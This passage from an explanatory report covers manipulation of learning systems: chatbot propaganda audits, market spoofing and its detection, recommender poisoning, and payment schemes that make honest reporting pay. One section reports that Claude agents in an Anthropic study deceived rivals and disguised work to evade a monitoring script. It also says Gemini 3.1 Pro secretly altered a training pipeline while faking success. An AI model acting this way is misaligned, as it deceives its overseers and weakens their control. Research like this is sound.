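More recent audits also give mixed results. Marchl and colleagues found that Claude repeated pro-Kremlin claims in 3 of 20 answers to prompts written like an ordinary user's, citing Russian state-affiliated sources each time. With only 20 prompts, one answer changes the rate by 5 percentage points. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a joint experiment with NewsGuard in which six chatbots were asked 30 questions based on false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots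 debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They left the stories unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, though the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

Audits that count links to known propaganda sites can miss some of the influence. For *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders labeled 2,183 search results in nine languages. A blocklist missed most of the pages that supported Russian propaganda narratives, because mainstream sites also carried such content.

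The chatbots in these audits could search the web, so a false answer may have come from a page the chatbot had just read. The results therefore can't show whether the network has changed what models learn in training. A better test would be to ask the same questions with search switched off, ideally comparing models trained before and after the network expanded.

The evidence that state media in general influence training is stronger. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *State media control influences large language models* that models describe governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less media freedom. Because this is only a correlation, they also traced the effect in a case study of China. But state media mostly write for human readers and would publish the same articles even if no model learned from them. By the test at the start of this report, their influence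 on models is therefore a side effect rather than shaping. The Pravda network's articles do count as shaping if its operators publish them for models to learn from.

### Agents that chose to mislead

In all these attacks, people decided to plant the text. Anthropic's study also includes an experiment in which agents came up with deception themselves. Three copies of the same Claude model had instructions to rewrite one program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. The researchers ran the experiment 120 times per model, for up to four hours each time.

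The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other's accounts, shut down each other's programs and disguised their own work, although nobody had told them to deceive. One agent planned to make its program identify itself as a rival's version, so that the rival's monitoring script would leave it alone. Another named a hostile script to look like routine system software. The agents stated these purposes in their working notes, which is good evidence that the deception was deliberate in the strongest of the three senses described earlier.

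Some of this deception targeted a monitoring script, which follows fixed rules and can't learn, so it wasn't shaping. Some agents also disguised harmful code as another agent's work, which comes closer to shaping because it could change whom the victim blames and fights next. Anthropic didn't test whether agents would drop these tactics against rivals that couldn't learn. The incompatible instructions made conflict likely, but Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

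In a separate test scenario from Anthropic, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered a training pipeline and let the run appear successful.

Microsoft's tests are harder to classify. The agents that made up evidence against the accused agent misled others, but nothing indicates that they intended to, and language models often state falsehoods without intending to mislead. In none of these experiments did researchers observe an agent planting text in another's memory or training data on its own initiative.

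### Changing a rule-maker's choice

An agent can also gain by changing the options that a rule-maker has to consider. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, call one version of this the "Poisoned Apple" effect. In their example, Alice and Bob each choose a language model to bargain for them over a sum of money. A regulator sets the bargaining rules, such as whether the models may exchange messages, and wants the fairest result. If Alice's agreed share is p, fairness is

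$$1-4(p-0.5)^2$$

so an equal split scores 1. Alice then releases a new model that both sides may use.

| | Fairness | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules, before the release | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Old rules, after the release | 0.976 | | |
| New rules, after the release | 0.990 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

Under the old rules, Alice would use the new model, and fairness would fall to 0.976, the score for a split of about 58 to 42. The regulator avoids this by switching to the rules that score 0.990. Neither player uses the new model under those rules, but Alice still ends up better off and Bob worse off.

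This differs from planting data because the regulator already knows how every model would perform under every set of rules. It always picks the fairest option, and the release changes which option that is. Cleaner data therefore wouldn't protect the regulator, though it would help a trader misled by a false order.

To see how often this could happen, Shapira and colleagues used results from 80,100 simulated games of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion among 13 language models. They calculated what would happen if each model were added to every possible set of the others. In many cases, one player gained and the other lost. In up to about 30% of those cases, the regulator had changed the rules and neither player used the new model.

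Letting the regulator ban one model made the effect more common. In bargaining games where the regulator wanted fairness, its rate rose from 25.0% to 40.6%, because releasing a model could then influence both the rules and which model the regulator banned. The rate fell once the regulator could ban enough models.

The researchers generated all these releases by computer, so no company or agent chose to release a model for this purpose. To do it deliberately, Alice would have to predict how the regulator would respond, and the researchers didn't test whether an AI agent could make that prediction.

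## Detecting deliberate distortion

A regulator or platform that wants to stop false orders, fake accounts or planted text has to recognise them first, and many honest actions look the same. Cancelled orders are one example. Traders cancel about 95% of Nasdaq limit orders, as noted earlier, and *Continuous-time Modeling of Bid-Ask Spread and Price Dynamics in Limit Order Books* (2013) lists rates between 92% and 98% for ten stocks. According to *Fast and slow cancellations and trader behavior*, the cancellation rate rose from 5% in 1990 to above 94% in 2018, when about half of quotes lasted less than half a second. A review, *Limit Order Books* (2010), mentions a study of currency trading in which the rate exceeded 99.99%.

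Traders cancel many orders for innocent reasons. *Algos gone wild* (Khomyn and Putniņš, 2021) attributes the growth in orders per trade to the spread of trading across many exchanges. A market maker that posts the same offer on ten exchanges and sells on one may want to cancel the other nine. Cancellation is therefore very weak evidence of spoofing. Even if spoofers cancelled every false order and honest traders cancelled only 95% of their orders, a cancellation would multiply the odds of spoofing by 1/0.95, or about 1.05.

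### Rules about size, distance and timing

The simplest detectors check each of a trader's orders against fixed rules. The six filters that Brogaard and colleagues applied to Canadian stocks work this way. A bid counts as false only if it meets the size and timing conditions described earlier, is higher than the best bid at that moment, and comes from a trader who buys nothing in the same second.

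Brogaard and colleagues drew these filters partly from the criminal case against Coscia, but they could miss the Coscia cycle described earlier. His program bought 17 lots and sold them about a third of a second later. If the whole cycle fell within one clock second, each set of false orders shared that second with a real trade in the same direction, and the last filter excludes such cases. Two of his three large offers would also fail the price condition, because they didn't undercut the cheapest seller. Sarao's orders would fail it too, because they stayed several steps from the best price.

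The filters are strict because Brogaard and colleagues wanted to exclude market makers. To check that the filters had worked, they separately counted orders from traders who kept orders on both sides of the book and whose orders were 40 to 60% bids. Market quality was better when there was more of this market making, but worse on most measures when there was more spoofing. On average, therefore, the filters pick out something different from market making, though this can't show that any particular order was a spoof.

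### Sequence models and their labels

A model can also learn to detect manipulation from examples labelled honest or manipulative. Regulators have published few confirmed cases, so researchers usually have to create the labels themselves.

Veryzhenko, Nasrallah and Garcia (2024), in *Detecting spoofing in high frequency trading using machine learning techniques*, built a detector using 50 days of simulated trading by 1,100 ordinary traders and one spoofer. Of about 10.8 million orders, 43,877 were spoofing orders. The detector compares each new order with labelled ones on features such as price, size, timing and lifetime, and gives it the most common label among its nearest matches. They report that 99.4% of the detector's alerts were correct and that it missed 1.4% of the spoofing orders. But the spoofer acted only about five times a day, so its roughly 880 daily orders came in bunches that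 probably looked much alike, which would make them easier to detect. With real orders from the Euronext exchange in Paris, they found the method sensitive to details of its training data.

Lin and Yang (2025), in *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning*, instead added false orders to one day of real Nasdaq data for Cisco, Tesla and Intel. Each episode had 10 to 15 false orders on one side of the book and a real order on the other. Their best model reads market events in groups of 25, condenses each group into a short list of numbers and flags the groups that differ most from normal trading. It caught 95% of the manipulated orders in the test data, but only 40% of its alerts were correct. They scripted the trade that each set of false orders brought about, and the rest of the data is a recording, so the model could not learn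 how traders really respond to false orders.

A third approach is to label the data with a rule. *Detecting and Triaging Spoofing using Temporal Convolutional Networks* (Kularatnam and Stathaki, 2024) does this for five securities on five US exchanges. Its network uses ten successive states of the order book, each up to 30 price levels deep, and no later data. The table gives the results for the better of two versions. The F1 score, out of 100, combines precision with recall, the share of true cases that the model detects.

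| Sequences in the data | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| False bids and false offers only | 91% | 80 |
| False bids, false offers and neutral sequences | 86% | 46 |

The 91% is for telling false bids from false offers when every sequence contains one or the other. A real detector faces the harder task in the second row. The labels are also a weakness because they come from a rule. Kularatnam and Stathaki tested the network on labels from a slightly different rule, but even a perfect score would show only that it had learned to imitate a rule. They propose having experts review the flagged sequences, then ranking new alerts by their similarity to the confirmed cases, but they haven't tested this yet.

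### Estimating how far an order could move the price

Other methods start from what a spoofer is trying to achieve. Tao, Day and colleagues (2020), in *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading*, measure the balance of the order book as

$$i(v)=\frac{B}{B+A+w\,v}$$

B and A are the volumes of bids and offers, weighted by how much orders at each price level tend to affect the price. A false offer of v shares at a level with weight w lowers i. The expected price movement is μ(2i − 1), where μ is the average movement when the book holds almost only bids.

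Tao and colleagues estimated μ at 0.41 ticks for the mining company Agnico Eagle. Suppose A and B are both 100, so i is 0.5 and the expected movement is zero. A false offer of 400 shares at a level with weight 0.25 lowers i to 100/300, or 0.33, and the expected movement to −0.14 ticks, a fall that would benefit someone waiting to buy.

The buyer still has to trade at some point, so Tao and colleagues compare the order book just before and just after each purchase. False offers would distort the book before the purchase and disappear after it. Their method takes the pre-purchase readings from roughly the last hundred purchases and measures how far they are from the stock's usual pattern and from the pattern their model predicts under spoofing. A run of readings closer to the spoofing pattern is suspicious.

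A test of this method covered ten Toronto stocks over one week in June 2017. Suspicious runs were rare except in Toronto-Dominion Bank, where almost all of them came when spoofing would have been unprofitable. The data had no labels, so nobody can tell whether the few remaining runs were spoofs or whether the method missed others. The method also assumes that each stock's long-run pattern reflects honest trading, which would be wrong for a stock that someone spoofs regularly.

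Fabre and Challet used price predictions from their cryptocurrency network, described earlier, to calculate how much a spoofer could expect to gain from each order. They found that 31% of large orders over a few days in December 2024 could have spoofed the market. This figure measures only the opportunity to spoof. An honest fund's large order may move the price just as far, so the result helps narrow the search for spoofers but doesn't identify them.

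### Why most alerts can be wrong

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when manipulation is rare. If 1 sequence of orders in 10,000 is manipulative, and a detector catches 95% of these but also flags 1% of honest sequences, about 99% of the sequences it flags will be honest.

| | Manipulative | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Alerts | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |

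Only 95 of the 10,094 alerts (0.94%) are correct. For half of the alerts to be correct, the detector could flag at most about 1 in 10,500 honest sequences.

The share of alerts that are correct depends on how common manipulation is, which matters when reading published results. About 5% of the orders in Lin and Yang's test data were manipulated, and their figures imply that the model flagged about 7.5% of the honest ones. With the same error rates but only 1 manipulated order in 10,000, about 1 alert in 790 would be correct.

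Investigators can do much better by pooling alerts from the same account. With the detector in the table, an honest account with 1,000 sequences would set off about 10 alerts, while one that spoofed in 100 of them would set off about 104. Against a program as active as Coscia's, this evidence would have built up quickly. The calculation assumes that false alarms fall at random, but an honest market maker with an unusual style might set off the detector repeatedly.

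Pooling also requires knowing who placed each order. Public data rarely include this, and Tao and colleagues note that clearing houses mainly see which broker an order came through.

### Fake profiles in recommenders

Platforms at least know which account produced each click. But the base-rate problem remains because fake accounts can be rare. Mao and colleagues' indirect attack needed fake accounts equal to only 0.1% of users. On a platform with a million accounts, the detector in the table would flag 950 of the 1,000 fake accounts along with 9,990 genuine ones, so banning every flagged account would remove about ten genuine users for each fake one.

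One long-standing measure looks for accounts whose ratings differ from everyone else's, especially on items that few people have rated:

$$D_u=\frac{1}{N_u}\sum_i\frac{|r_{u,i}-\bar r_i|}{n_i}$$

Here N is the number of items user u has rated, r is the user's rating of item i, r̄ is the item's average rating and n is the number of ratings it has. If an account gives 5 stars to an obscure film that averages 2 stars from five ratings, that rating adds 3/5 = 0.6 to the sum. The same disagreement about a film with 1,000 ratings adds only 0.003. The measure is sensitive to efforts to promote obscure items, but someone who sincerely loves an obscure film also gets a high score.

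Detectors can also look for groups of accounts that behave too much alike. In the earlier example, twenty new accounts liked both a target item and a popular one. If one user in ten likes the popular item, about two of the twenty would like it by chance. The fact that all twenty did suggests coordination, though people who share one taste often share others. Such evidence can reveal a campaign without showing that its supporters are fake, as with the fans in Baumann and Mendler-Dünner's simulation.

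Many detectors rely on patterns from known attacks and can miss new ones. In *LoRec*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) tried to overcome this with a language model, whose general knowledge doesn't depend on examples of a particular attack. They found it could identify fake users from unfamiliar attacks, and used its assessments to give suspicious users less weight when training the recommender. As in most of the market studies, researchers had created the fake users, so the result doesn't show how many the method would find on a live platform.

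### Testing what an action was for

The methods so far look for suspicious patterns, but testing an agent's purpose requires an experiment. Wang and colleagues ran a simulated market with and without an agent's orders to measure how those orders affected the other traders. To learn why the agent places the orders, an investigator can apply the test for shaping from the start of this report, by removing the other traders' response and checking whether the orders are still worthwhile.

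In a rough example based on Cartea and colleagues' figures for Cisco, a large bid that turns a sell-heavy order book buy-heavy raises a market maker's chance of selling by 11 percentage points but carries an 18.5% risk that someone accepts the bid first. Suppose a sale is worth 10 to the market maker and an unwanted purchase costs it 4.

| | Traders respond | Response removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from a better chance of selling | 0.11 × 10 = 1.10 | 0 |
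| Expected cost of an unwanted purchase | 0.185 × 4 = 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Net value of the large bid | +0.36 | −0.74 |

A deceptive bid is profitable only if other traders react to it, while an honest bid could be worthwhile even if they don't, because the bidder wants the shares. Testing for this difference requires access to the agent and a simulator in which traders react realistically. Recorded data can't replace the simulator, because the traders in a recording don't respond when an order is added or removed afterwards.

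A related tool measures how strongly one agent's action influences another's. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2019), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare what agent B does after A's actual action with what B would do on average across the actions A might have taken:

$$I=\sum_b p(b\mid a)\,\log_2\frac{p(b\mid a)}{\sum_{a'}p(a')\,p(b\mid a')}$$

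Suppose A posts a large offer half the time, and B sells with probability 0.8 when A posts the offer and 0.2 when A doesn't. B's average probability of selling is 0.5, and the influence of posting the offer is 0.8 log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.5), or about 0.28 bits. If B ignored A, the influence would be zero.

A high influence score doesn't show that an agent has a harmful purpose. Jaques and colleagues rewarded agents for influencing each other, and the agents coordinated better. The score also measures only A's effect on B's next action. To detect an effect on learning, an investigator would have to compare B's later policy after different actions by A.

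*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward et al., 2023) defines deception using belief and intention, and defines both through behaviour, so the definition doesn't depend on looking inside the agent. One agent deceives another if it intentionally causes the other to believe something false that it doesn't believe itself. Roughly, an agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim was true, and would act differently if it observed that the claim was false. It intends an outcome if causing that outcome is a reason for its choice, so that some other choice would serve it just as well if the outcome were guaranteed anyway.

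When a spoofer posts a bid for 200 shares, other traders come to believe, falsely, that someone wants those shares. The spoofer itself doesn't act as though it wants them. If the other traders were certain to hold that belief anyway, the spoofer would do better not to bid, since the bid could only bring it shares it doesn't want. Creating that belief is therefore part of the reason for the bid, so the bid counts as deception.

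The definition of deception covers only some kinds of shaping. In the open form of signal jamming, the entrant knows about the price cut and ends up uninformed without believing anything false. The leader that steered a learner by switching from Up to Down gave it real payoffs. An investigator who looked only for deception would miss both. An action that meets the definition does not necessarily meet a legal standard of intent, as García Arenas's analysis of learned orders showed.

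### Manipulators that adapt, and what data can reveal

A detector's measured accuracy applies to the behaviour in its test data, and manipulators who know about the detector have a reason to change that behaviour. *Market Manipulation* (Wang and Wellman, 2020) modelled this contest with two networks. One modified a simulated spoofer's orders, and the other was trained to distinguish them from a market maker's. The modified orders resembled the market maker's and looked quite different from the original spoofing. This process can also help regulators by supplying new kinds of manipulation on which to train a detector. A low score from a single known detector is still poor evidence of honesty, as the losses beside Byrd's guided learners suggested.

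Regulators may respond by keeping their criteria vague. Brogaard and colleagues think the official definition of spoofing is ambiguous partly to discourage spoofing. The ambiguity also leaves honest traders less sure what the rules allow.

There is also a limit that no improvement in the detector can remove. Franzmeyer and colleagues, in *Illusory Attacks*, study an adversary that alters what an agent observes. If the altered sequences have exactly the same probabilities as normal ones, no statistical test on those sequences can do better than guessing. They also consider attacks that are close to normal, measuring the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. If P describes normal sequences and Q manipulated ones, a standard inequality limits every possible detector:

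$$\text{detection rate}-\text{false-alarm rate}\ \le\ \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)}$$

With a divergence of 0.02, the right-hand side is 0.1, so a detector that flags 1% of normal sequences can catch at most 11% of manipulated ones. More data may help, since over 50 independent sequences the divergence adds up to 1 and the right-hand side rises to about 0.71. But a divergence of exactly zero stays at zero however many sequences the detector sees.

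The limit of detection depends on which data the detector receives. Two streams of orders that look identical in an anonymous order book can look very different once an investigator knows which account placed each order. In Coscia's case, the FCA could compare how often his small and large orders filled. A trader who saw only the public book could not have made that comparison. This is one reason to look for ways to reduce the harm from spoofing without detecting each case, as Wang and colleagues do.

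## Learners and markets that are harder to mislead

An exchange can make spoofing less profitable without identifying the false orders, by changing what traders see or how much they pay to cancel an order. Traders can also change how they learn. These defences either lose some honest information or make honest trading more expensive, so they are worthwhile only if they prevent more harm than they cause.

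### Hiding the best prices

Wang and colleagues tested an exchange that "cloaks" its order book by hiding the K best price levels on each side. It shows the rest and still reports every trade immediately. The spoofer can no longer see the best bid, so it places its false bid one tick below the highest visible one, where it misleads learners less. The spoofer also can't easily see how many genuine orders are ahead of its false bid and protect it from being filled.

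The simulated market had 64 ordinary traders and an exploiter like the one described earlier, which could choose whether to spoof, and all of them could adapt their strategies to the cloaking. The table gives the ordinary traders' total surplus in equilibrium and, in brackets, the probability that the exploiter spoofed. Where a setting had several equilibria, the table gives a range. The surplus figures are midpoints of 95% confidence intervals.

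| Levels hidden (K) | Small shocks, very noisy readings | Medium shocks, medium noise | Large shocks, clear readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41,793 (100%) | 41,753–41,777 (100%) | 41,710 (100%) |
| 1 | 41,948 (0%) | 41,890–42,033 (0–71%) | 41,192–41,593 (0–100%) |
| 2 | 41,894 (0%) | 41,823 (90%) | 41,211 (100%) |
| 4 | 41,664–41,672 (0–8%) | 38,917–41,769 (0–62%) | 39,680 (0%) |

Hiding one level of the order book worked best with small or medium shocks. With small shocks, spoofing cost the ordinary traders 432 when the whole book was visible. Hiding one level cost them 277 because they had less information, but it ended the spoofing, for a net gain of 155, or about 0.4%. These gains are small, and several of the confidence intervals overlap.

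With large shocks, cloaking did more harm than good. Prices move so quickly that a hidden order may be out of date by the time it becomes visible. Hiding four levels stopped the spoofing, but only because every trader had given up learning from the order book.

The fall in spoofing that Lee and colleagues found after Korea's exchange changed its disclosure rule offers some support from a real market.

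### Probing for the hidden levels

A spoofer can try to uncover the hidden prices. Suppose the three best bids are 100, 98 and 95, and the exchange hides one level, so traders see 98 as the highest bid. The spoofer bids for a single unit at 101. That bid becomes the hidden one, and 100 becomes visible. The spoofer then posts its large false bid at 99 and cancels the small one, so the false bid is the highest that traders can see. Without probing, it would have bid 97. The spoofer risks someone accepting the small bid before it is cancelled.

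In all ten equilibria that Wang and colleagues examined, a spoofer that raised its probes in steps starting at 2 ticks earned more than the exploiter had without probing, provided it could make between three and nine attempts per time step. They still conclude that the effort and risk of probing generally exceed the gains, arguing that so many orders may be impractical and would attract attention. Those problems may not stop a fast program in a market where traders already cancel most orders. Their stronger argument is that the spoofer's profit varied erratically with its settings, so reliably profitable settings would be hard to find.

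### Changing the learning rule

Traders can protect themselves without waiting for the exchange to act. A false bid just below the best bid usually forms the second price level, so Wang and colleagues tried a "blocking" rule that leaves one chosen level out of the learner's record. When nobody was spoofing, learners that ignored the second level earned as much as before, an average of 649 to 658 each, depending on the environment. Learners that ignored the best bid and ask earned 8 to 10 less.

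The spoofer could respond by moving its false bid down a level. Even against learners that read the whole order book, this cut the extra profit from spoofing by almost three-quarters, from 61 to 17 with medium shocks and from 42 to 11 in the other two environments. Under the blocking rule, the spoofer can therefore either leave its bid where learners ignore it or move it to where it has less effect.

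Another rule corrects for bias in the learned belief by having the learner calculate its best price as usual, then shift it by a random amount. Shifting the price in its own favor, as insurance against manipulation, usually lowered the learner's earnings. It did better when it shifted the price slightly against itself, for example by bidding up to 10 more when prices were around 100,000.

False bids already make buyers pay too much, but traders who follow the standard rule still hold out for too good a price, because the rule accounts only for the current order and not for later chances to trade. Offering a little more produces more trades, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the prices of those trades then give learners better information.

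The next table shows total surplus with small shocks when every trader uses the same rule and remembers the last two trades. Each row is an equilibrium both with and without spoofing.

| Learning rule | No spoofing | Spoofing | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41,656 | 41,347 | 309 |
| Ignore the second level | 41,737 | 41,737 | 0 |
| Adjust the price by up to 10 | 42,595 | 42,560 | 35 |
| Both changes | 42,599 | 42,598 | 1 |

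The price adjustment mainly makes learners better traders, while blocking protects them from the false bids. It was less clear that combining the two protected learners when shocks were large. Surplus then ranged from 41,765 to 41,965 without spoofing and from 41,518 to 41,876 with it.

Blocking also has a coordination problem. When Wang and colleagues let traders choose between blocking and the standard rule, every trader still used the standard rule in some equilibria with spoofing. No trader in those equilibria could gain by switching alone, presumably because it would still be learning from the other traders' distorted prices.

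### Making orders harder to cancel

Tao and colleagues point out that spoofing has relatively little downside when the spoofer's orders are unlikely to execute. A minimum resting time, which stops traders from cancelling an order too soon, would make execution more likely.

For example, Coscia's program withdrew its false offer of 54 lots at 115.87 almost at once, and found a buyer at 115.88 about a third of a second later. If the exchange had required orders to stay for half a second, the 54 lots would still have been on offer at the lower price, and the buyer would have taken those first.

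An honest market maker would face the same danger. If news arrives just after it posts an offer, faster traders can buy at the old price before it can cancel. *Libra*, a design for matching orders on exchanges, has an optional feature that lets cancellations overtake other orders, the reverse of a resting time. *Libra* (2019) reports that this prevented a share of trades that grew from 0.5% to over 1%. It would also help a spoofer withdraw in time.

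Another option is a batch auction, in which the exchange collects orders for a short period and completes all the trades at a single price. *On Market Design and Latency Arbitrage* (2022) lists less frequent trading among the proposals for curbing traders who profit from being faster. Market makers could update their offers before each auction, so batching should burden them less than a resting time would, though everyone would have to wait to trade. If traders can see the orders as they accumulate, a spoofer can still post a large bid early and cancel it just before the auction. Keeping the orders secret prevents this, but it also hides the honest information that learners use.

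### What happened when exchanges charged for excess orders

Exchanges have more experience with fees, and several have charged firms that place too many orders for each completed trade. Some economists have proposed charging for canceled orders to discourage manipulation, while critics warn that this would drive away honest market makers and could slow a market's recovery from a crash.

Italy's stock exchange introduced such a fee in April 2012, at the request of regulators concerned about manipulation. Each day, it charged a firm 1 cent for every order beyond 100 per trade, with higher rates beyond 500 and 1,000 orders per trade and a daily limit of €1,000 per firm. A firm with 200 trades and 60,000 orders in a day would have 40,000 excess orders and pay €400.

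*Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity* (Friederich and Payne, 2015) compared 51 Italian stocks with 51 similar stocks from other eurozone countries, using two months of data on either side of the change. The volume on offer fell by about 20% at the best Italian prices and by about 30% across the best five price levels. Trades moved prices about 45% more. The volume on offer also fell across all the exchanges that traded these stocks combined, so market makers had not just moved elsewhere.

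Oslo's exchange designed its fee to spare market makers by not counting orders that stay for more than a second or that improve on the best price. Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard (2017), in *Throttling hyperactive robots*, found that traders reduced their orders per trade without any loss of market quality, a result they contrast with a Canadian study by Malinova, Park and Riordan. In India, however, Aggarwal, Panchapagesan and Thomas found that a fee on all orders improved the market, while one on selected orders had little effect.

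| Market | Orders that counted | Effect on market quality |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | All, above 100 per trade in a day | Less volume on offer, spread unchanged |
| Oslo | Short-lived ones that didn't improve the price, above 70 per trade in a month | Little change |
| Canada | All, with the fee also depending on trades | Spread 9% wider |
| India | All | Better |
| India | Selected orders only | Little change |

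The objection about honest traders therefore holds for some markets but not in general. These results concern market quality and don't show how much spoofing the fees prevented.

The fees might not catch much spoofing. Coscia's full cycle used eight orders, six of them false, and completed at least two trades. That is at most four orders per trade, far below the Italian threshold of 100. Even if most of his cycles had failed, he would probably have paid nothing. Oslo's exemptions would also have covered his false offer at 115.87, because it undercut the cheapest seller. A fee on the number of orders falls mainly on traders who update their prices often, many of whom are market makers.

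South Korea is considering a similar fee for its stock market. Park's *Retail investors always lose* describes a bill that would let exchanges charge for or restrict excessive orders without having to prove intent to manipulate, which is difficult to establish for a learning algorithm. In September 2026, the authorities were discussing a maximum fee of 1 million won a day for each account or algorithm, according to *Retail Investors' Tears* (Kim and Park, 2026). A low maximum may still change behaviour, as Italy's did. Friederich and Payne suspect that the few firms affected there were afraid of provoking tougher rules.

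### Discarding extreme reports

Outside markets, many learners combine reports from several sources, such as ratings, sensor readings or other agents' estimates. An average weights every report equally, so a single false report can move it by any amount. If nine sources report 10 and one reports 100, the average is 19. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest reports before averaging, which gives 10.

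In general, sort n reports from smallest to largest and drop k from each end:

$$T_k=\frac{1}{n-2k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{n-k}x_{(i)}$$

If a learner drops the k highest and k lowest reports, and at most k reports are false, the result always lies within the range of the honest ones. Any false report that remains has k dropped reports above it and k below. At most k − 1 other reports can be false, so at least one honest report is at least as high and another is at least as low.

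Dropping the highest and lowest 10% of reports tolerates up to 10% false reports. The median, which keeps only the middle of the sorted list, tolerates any share below half. No rule that treats all sources alike can tolerate half, because if five sources report 10 and five report 100, the numbers don't show which group is honest.

False reports can still have some influence within these limits. Suppose nine honest sources each report a different whole number from 6 to 14, and a tenth falsely reports 100. The average rises from 10 to 19, while the trimmed mean rises from 10 to 10.5. A false report of 14 would raise the trimmed mean by the same amount without standing out from the honest reports.

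Trimming also removes honest people who disagree with the majority. In the earlier example of popular and niche books, nine readers out of 109 rated the niche book 1 and the rest rated it 0. A trimmed mean that drops the top and bottom 10% of ratings discards all nine of those ratings and gives exactly 0. A trader with early news of a takeover would also look like an outlier.

### Robust recommenders and learning agents

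For a recommender, the share of false reports on each item matters more than the share across the platform. The earlier target item had only four genuine likes, so twenty fake accounts supplied 83% of its data, and even a median is unreliable once more than half the data is false. Systems that retrieve text have the same weakness. If all five passages that a language model receives are planted, following the majority of them does not help.

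A gentler approach is to reduce the weight of suspicious sources instead of removing them, as the LoRec recommender does with users that a language model flags as fake. If the report of 100 has a tenth of the normal weight, the average becomes (90 + 10)/9.1, or about 11. A sincere minority would keep some influence, but so would an attacker, and the result depends on how well the system identifies suspicious sources.

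In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a developer can train an agent alongside others that sometimes send false signals, so that it learns how far to trust them. How much reward the agent gives up by being cautious depends on how much deception the developer prepares it for. Suppose acting on a signal earns a reward of 10 if the signal is honest and 2 if it is false, while ignoring it earns 7. Acting on the signal earns more on average as long as fewer than three in eight signals are false. An agent trained for the worst case would always ignore the signal, and would miss out on 3 in every round in which the signal was honest.

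This training helps little if an attacker controls an agent's only feedback. In Yao and colleagues' attack, for example, the victim had no honest reports about other actions to compare with the false ones. Slower learning makes a group more tolerant of such corruption, but it also delays the group's response to real changes. Low swap regret is the better protection when someone arranges real payoffs to steer a learner, because there is then no false report to discard.

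## Making honest signals and cooperation pay

The defences in the last section limit what a false order or report can achieve. Another approach changes the sender's incentives so that a self-interested agent gains more by being honest or cooperating.

### Competitors that train a model together

Firms can train a shared model without pooling their data. Each computes an update from its own records, and a server averages the updates and sends back the result. If the firms compete, each wants an accurate model for itself and inaccurate ones for its rivals. Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, write firm i's reward as

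$$R^i=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}E_j-\lambda_i E_i$$

where N is the number of firms, E is the squared error of a firm's final estimate, and λ is how much firm i cares about its own accuracy.

Suppose two delivery firms, A and B, want to know the average delivery time in a city, and a server averages their reports. A's records show 20 minutes and B's show 22, so honest reports would average 21. Instead, A tosses a coin to decide whether to add 6 minutes to its report or subtract 6, which moves the server's average to 24 or 18. A knows how the coin fell, so it can correct the result and recover 21. B can't, and the random 3-minute shift raises the expected squared error of its estimate by 9. Since A's reward includes B's squared error, A's expected reward also rises by 9.

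A would gain even more by adding more noise. Dorner and colleagues prove that this game has no equilibrium in which every firm's distortion stays finite, because if a firm puts any weight on the server's average, its rivals have a reason to corrupt that average.

Their remedy is to charge each firm for disagreeing with the average. If firm i reports mᵢ and the average report is m̄, the firm pays

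$$p_i=C\,(m_i-\bar m)^2$$

| | A is honest | A adds or subtracts 6 |
|---|---|---|
| A's report | 20 | 26 or 14 |
| Server's average | 21 | 24 or 18 |
| A's distance from the average | 1 | 2 or 4 |
| A's expected payment | C | 10C |
| Expected rise in B's squared error | 0 | 9 |

The noise gains A 9 and costs it an extra 9C, so honesty pays better if C is above 1.

With only two firms, however, B is always as far from the average as A, so B also pays 10C although it was honest. With three or more, the server can give each firm the average of what the others paid:

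$$p'_i=C\,(m_i-\bar m)^2-\frac{C}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}(m_j-\bar m)^2$$

If one of three firms adds the same noise, it expects to pay 12C more, and each honest firm expects to receive 6C. The noise raises the honest firms' expected squared errors by 4 each, so the firm does better by being honest if C is above 1/3. For N firms, C must exceed 1/((N − 1)² − 1), which is 1/80 for ten firms. When everyone is honest, each firm's expected net payment is zero.

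This result assumes that firms value money and accuracy on the same scale, that their data come from a common source, and that no firm bases its distortion on extra knowledge of the true answer. A firm with unusual customers might pay heavily for an honest report and decide not to take part, even though its data could be especially useful. A large group of colluding firms could also pull the average towards its own false reports and so reduce its payments.

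Dorner and colleagues also describe a version without money, in which the server sends noisier results to firms whose reports look suspicious. An attempt to formalise the proof with a language model exposed a gap. A firm that ignored the server's results would lose nothing from the noise, so it could sabotage its rivals freely. This version works only if every firm relies on the server's results to some extent.

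They tested the payments on neural networks that learned to recognise handwriting or classify tweets, with a third of the contributors adding noise. When the payments were large enough, contributors did best by adding almost no noise. In the handwriting test, 90% of honest contributors paid less than 0.006 each even when the payment rate was high, while heavy noise raised the model's prediction error by 0.042 on the same scale. Replacing the average with a median, as in the robust methods of the last section, did not remove the incentive to cheat, because contributors could do as much damage by adding more noise.

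### Scoring reports against one another

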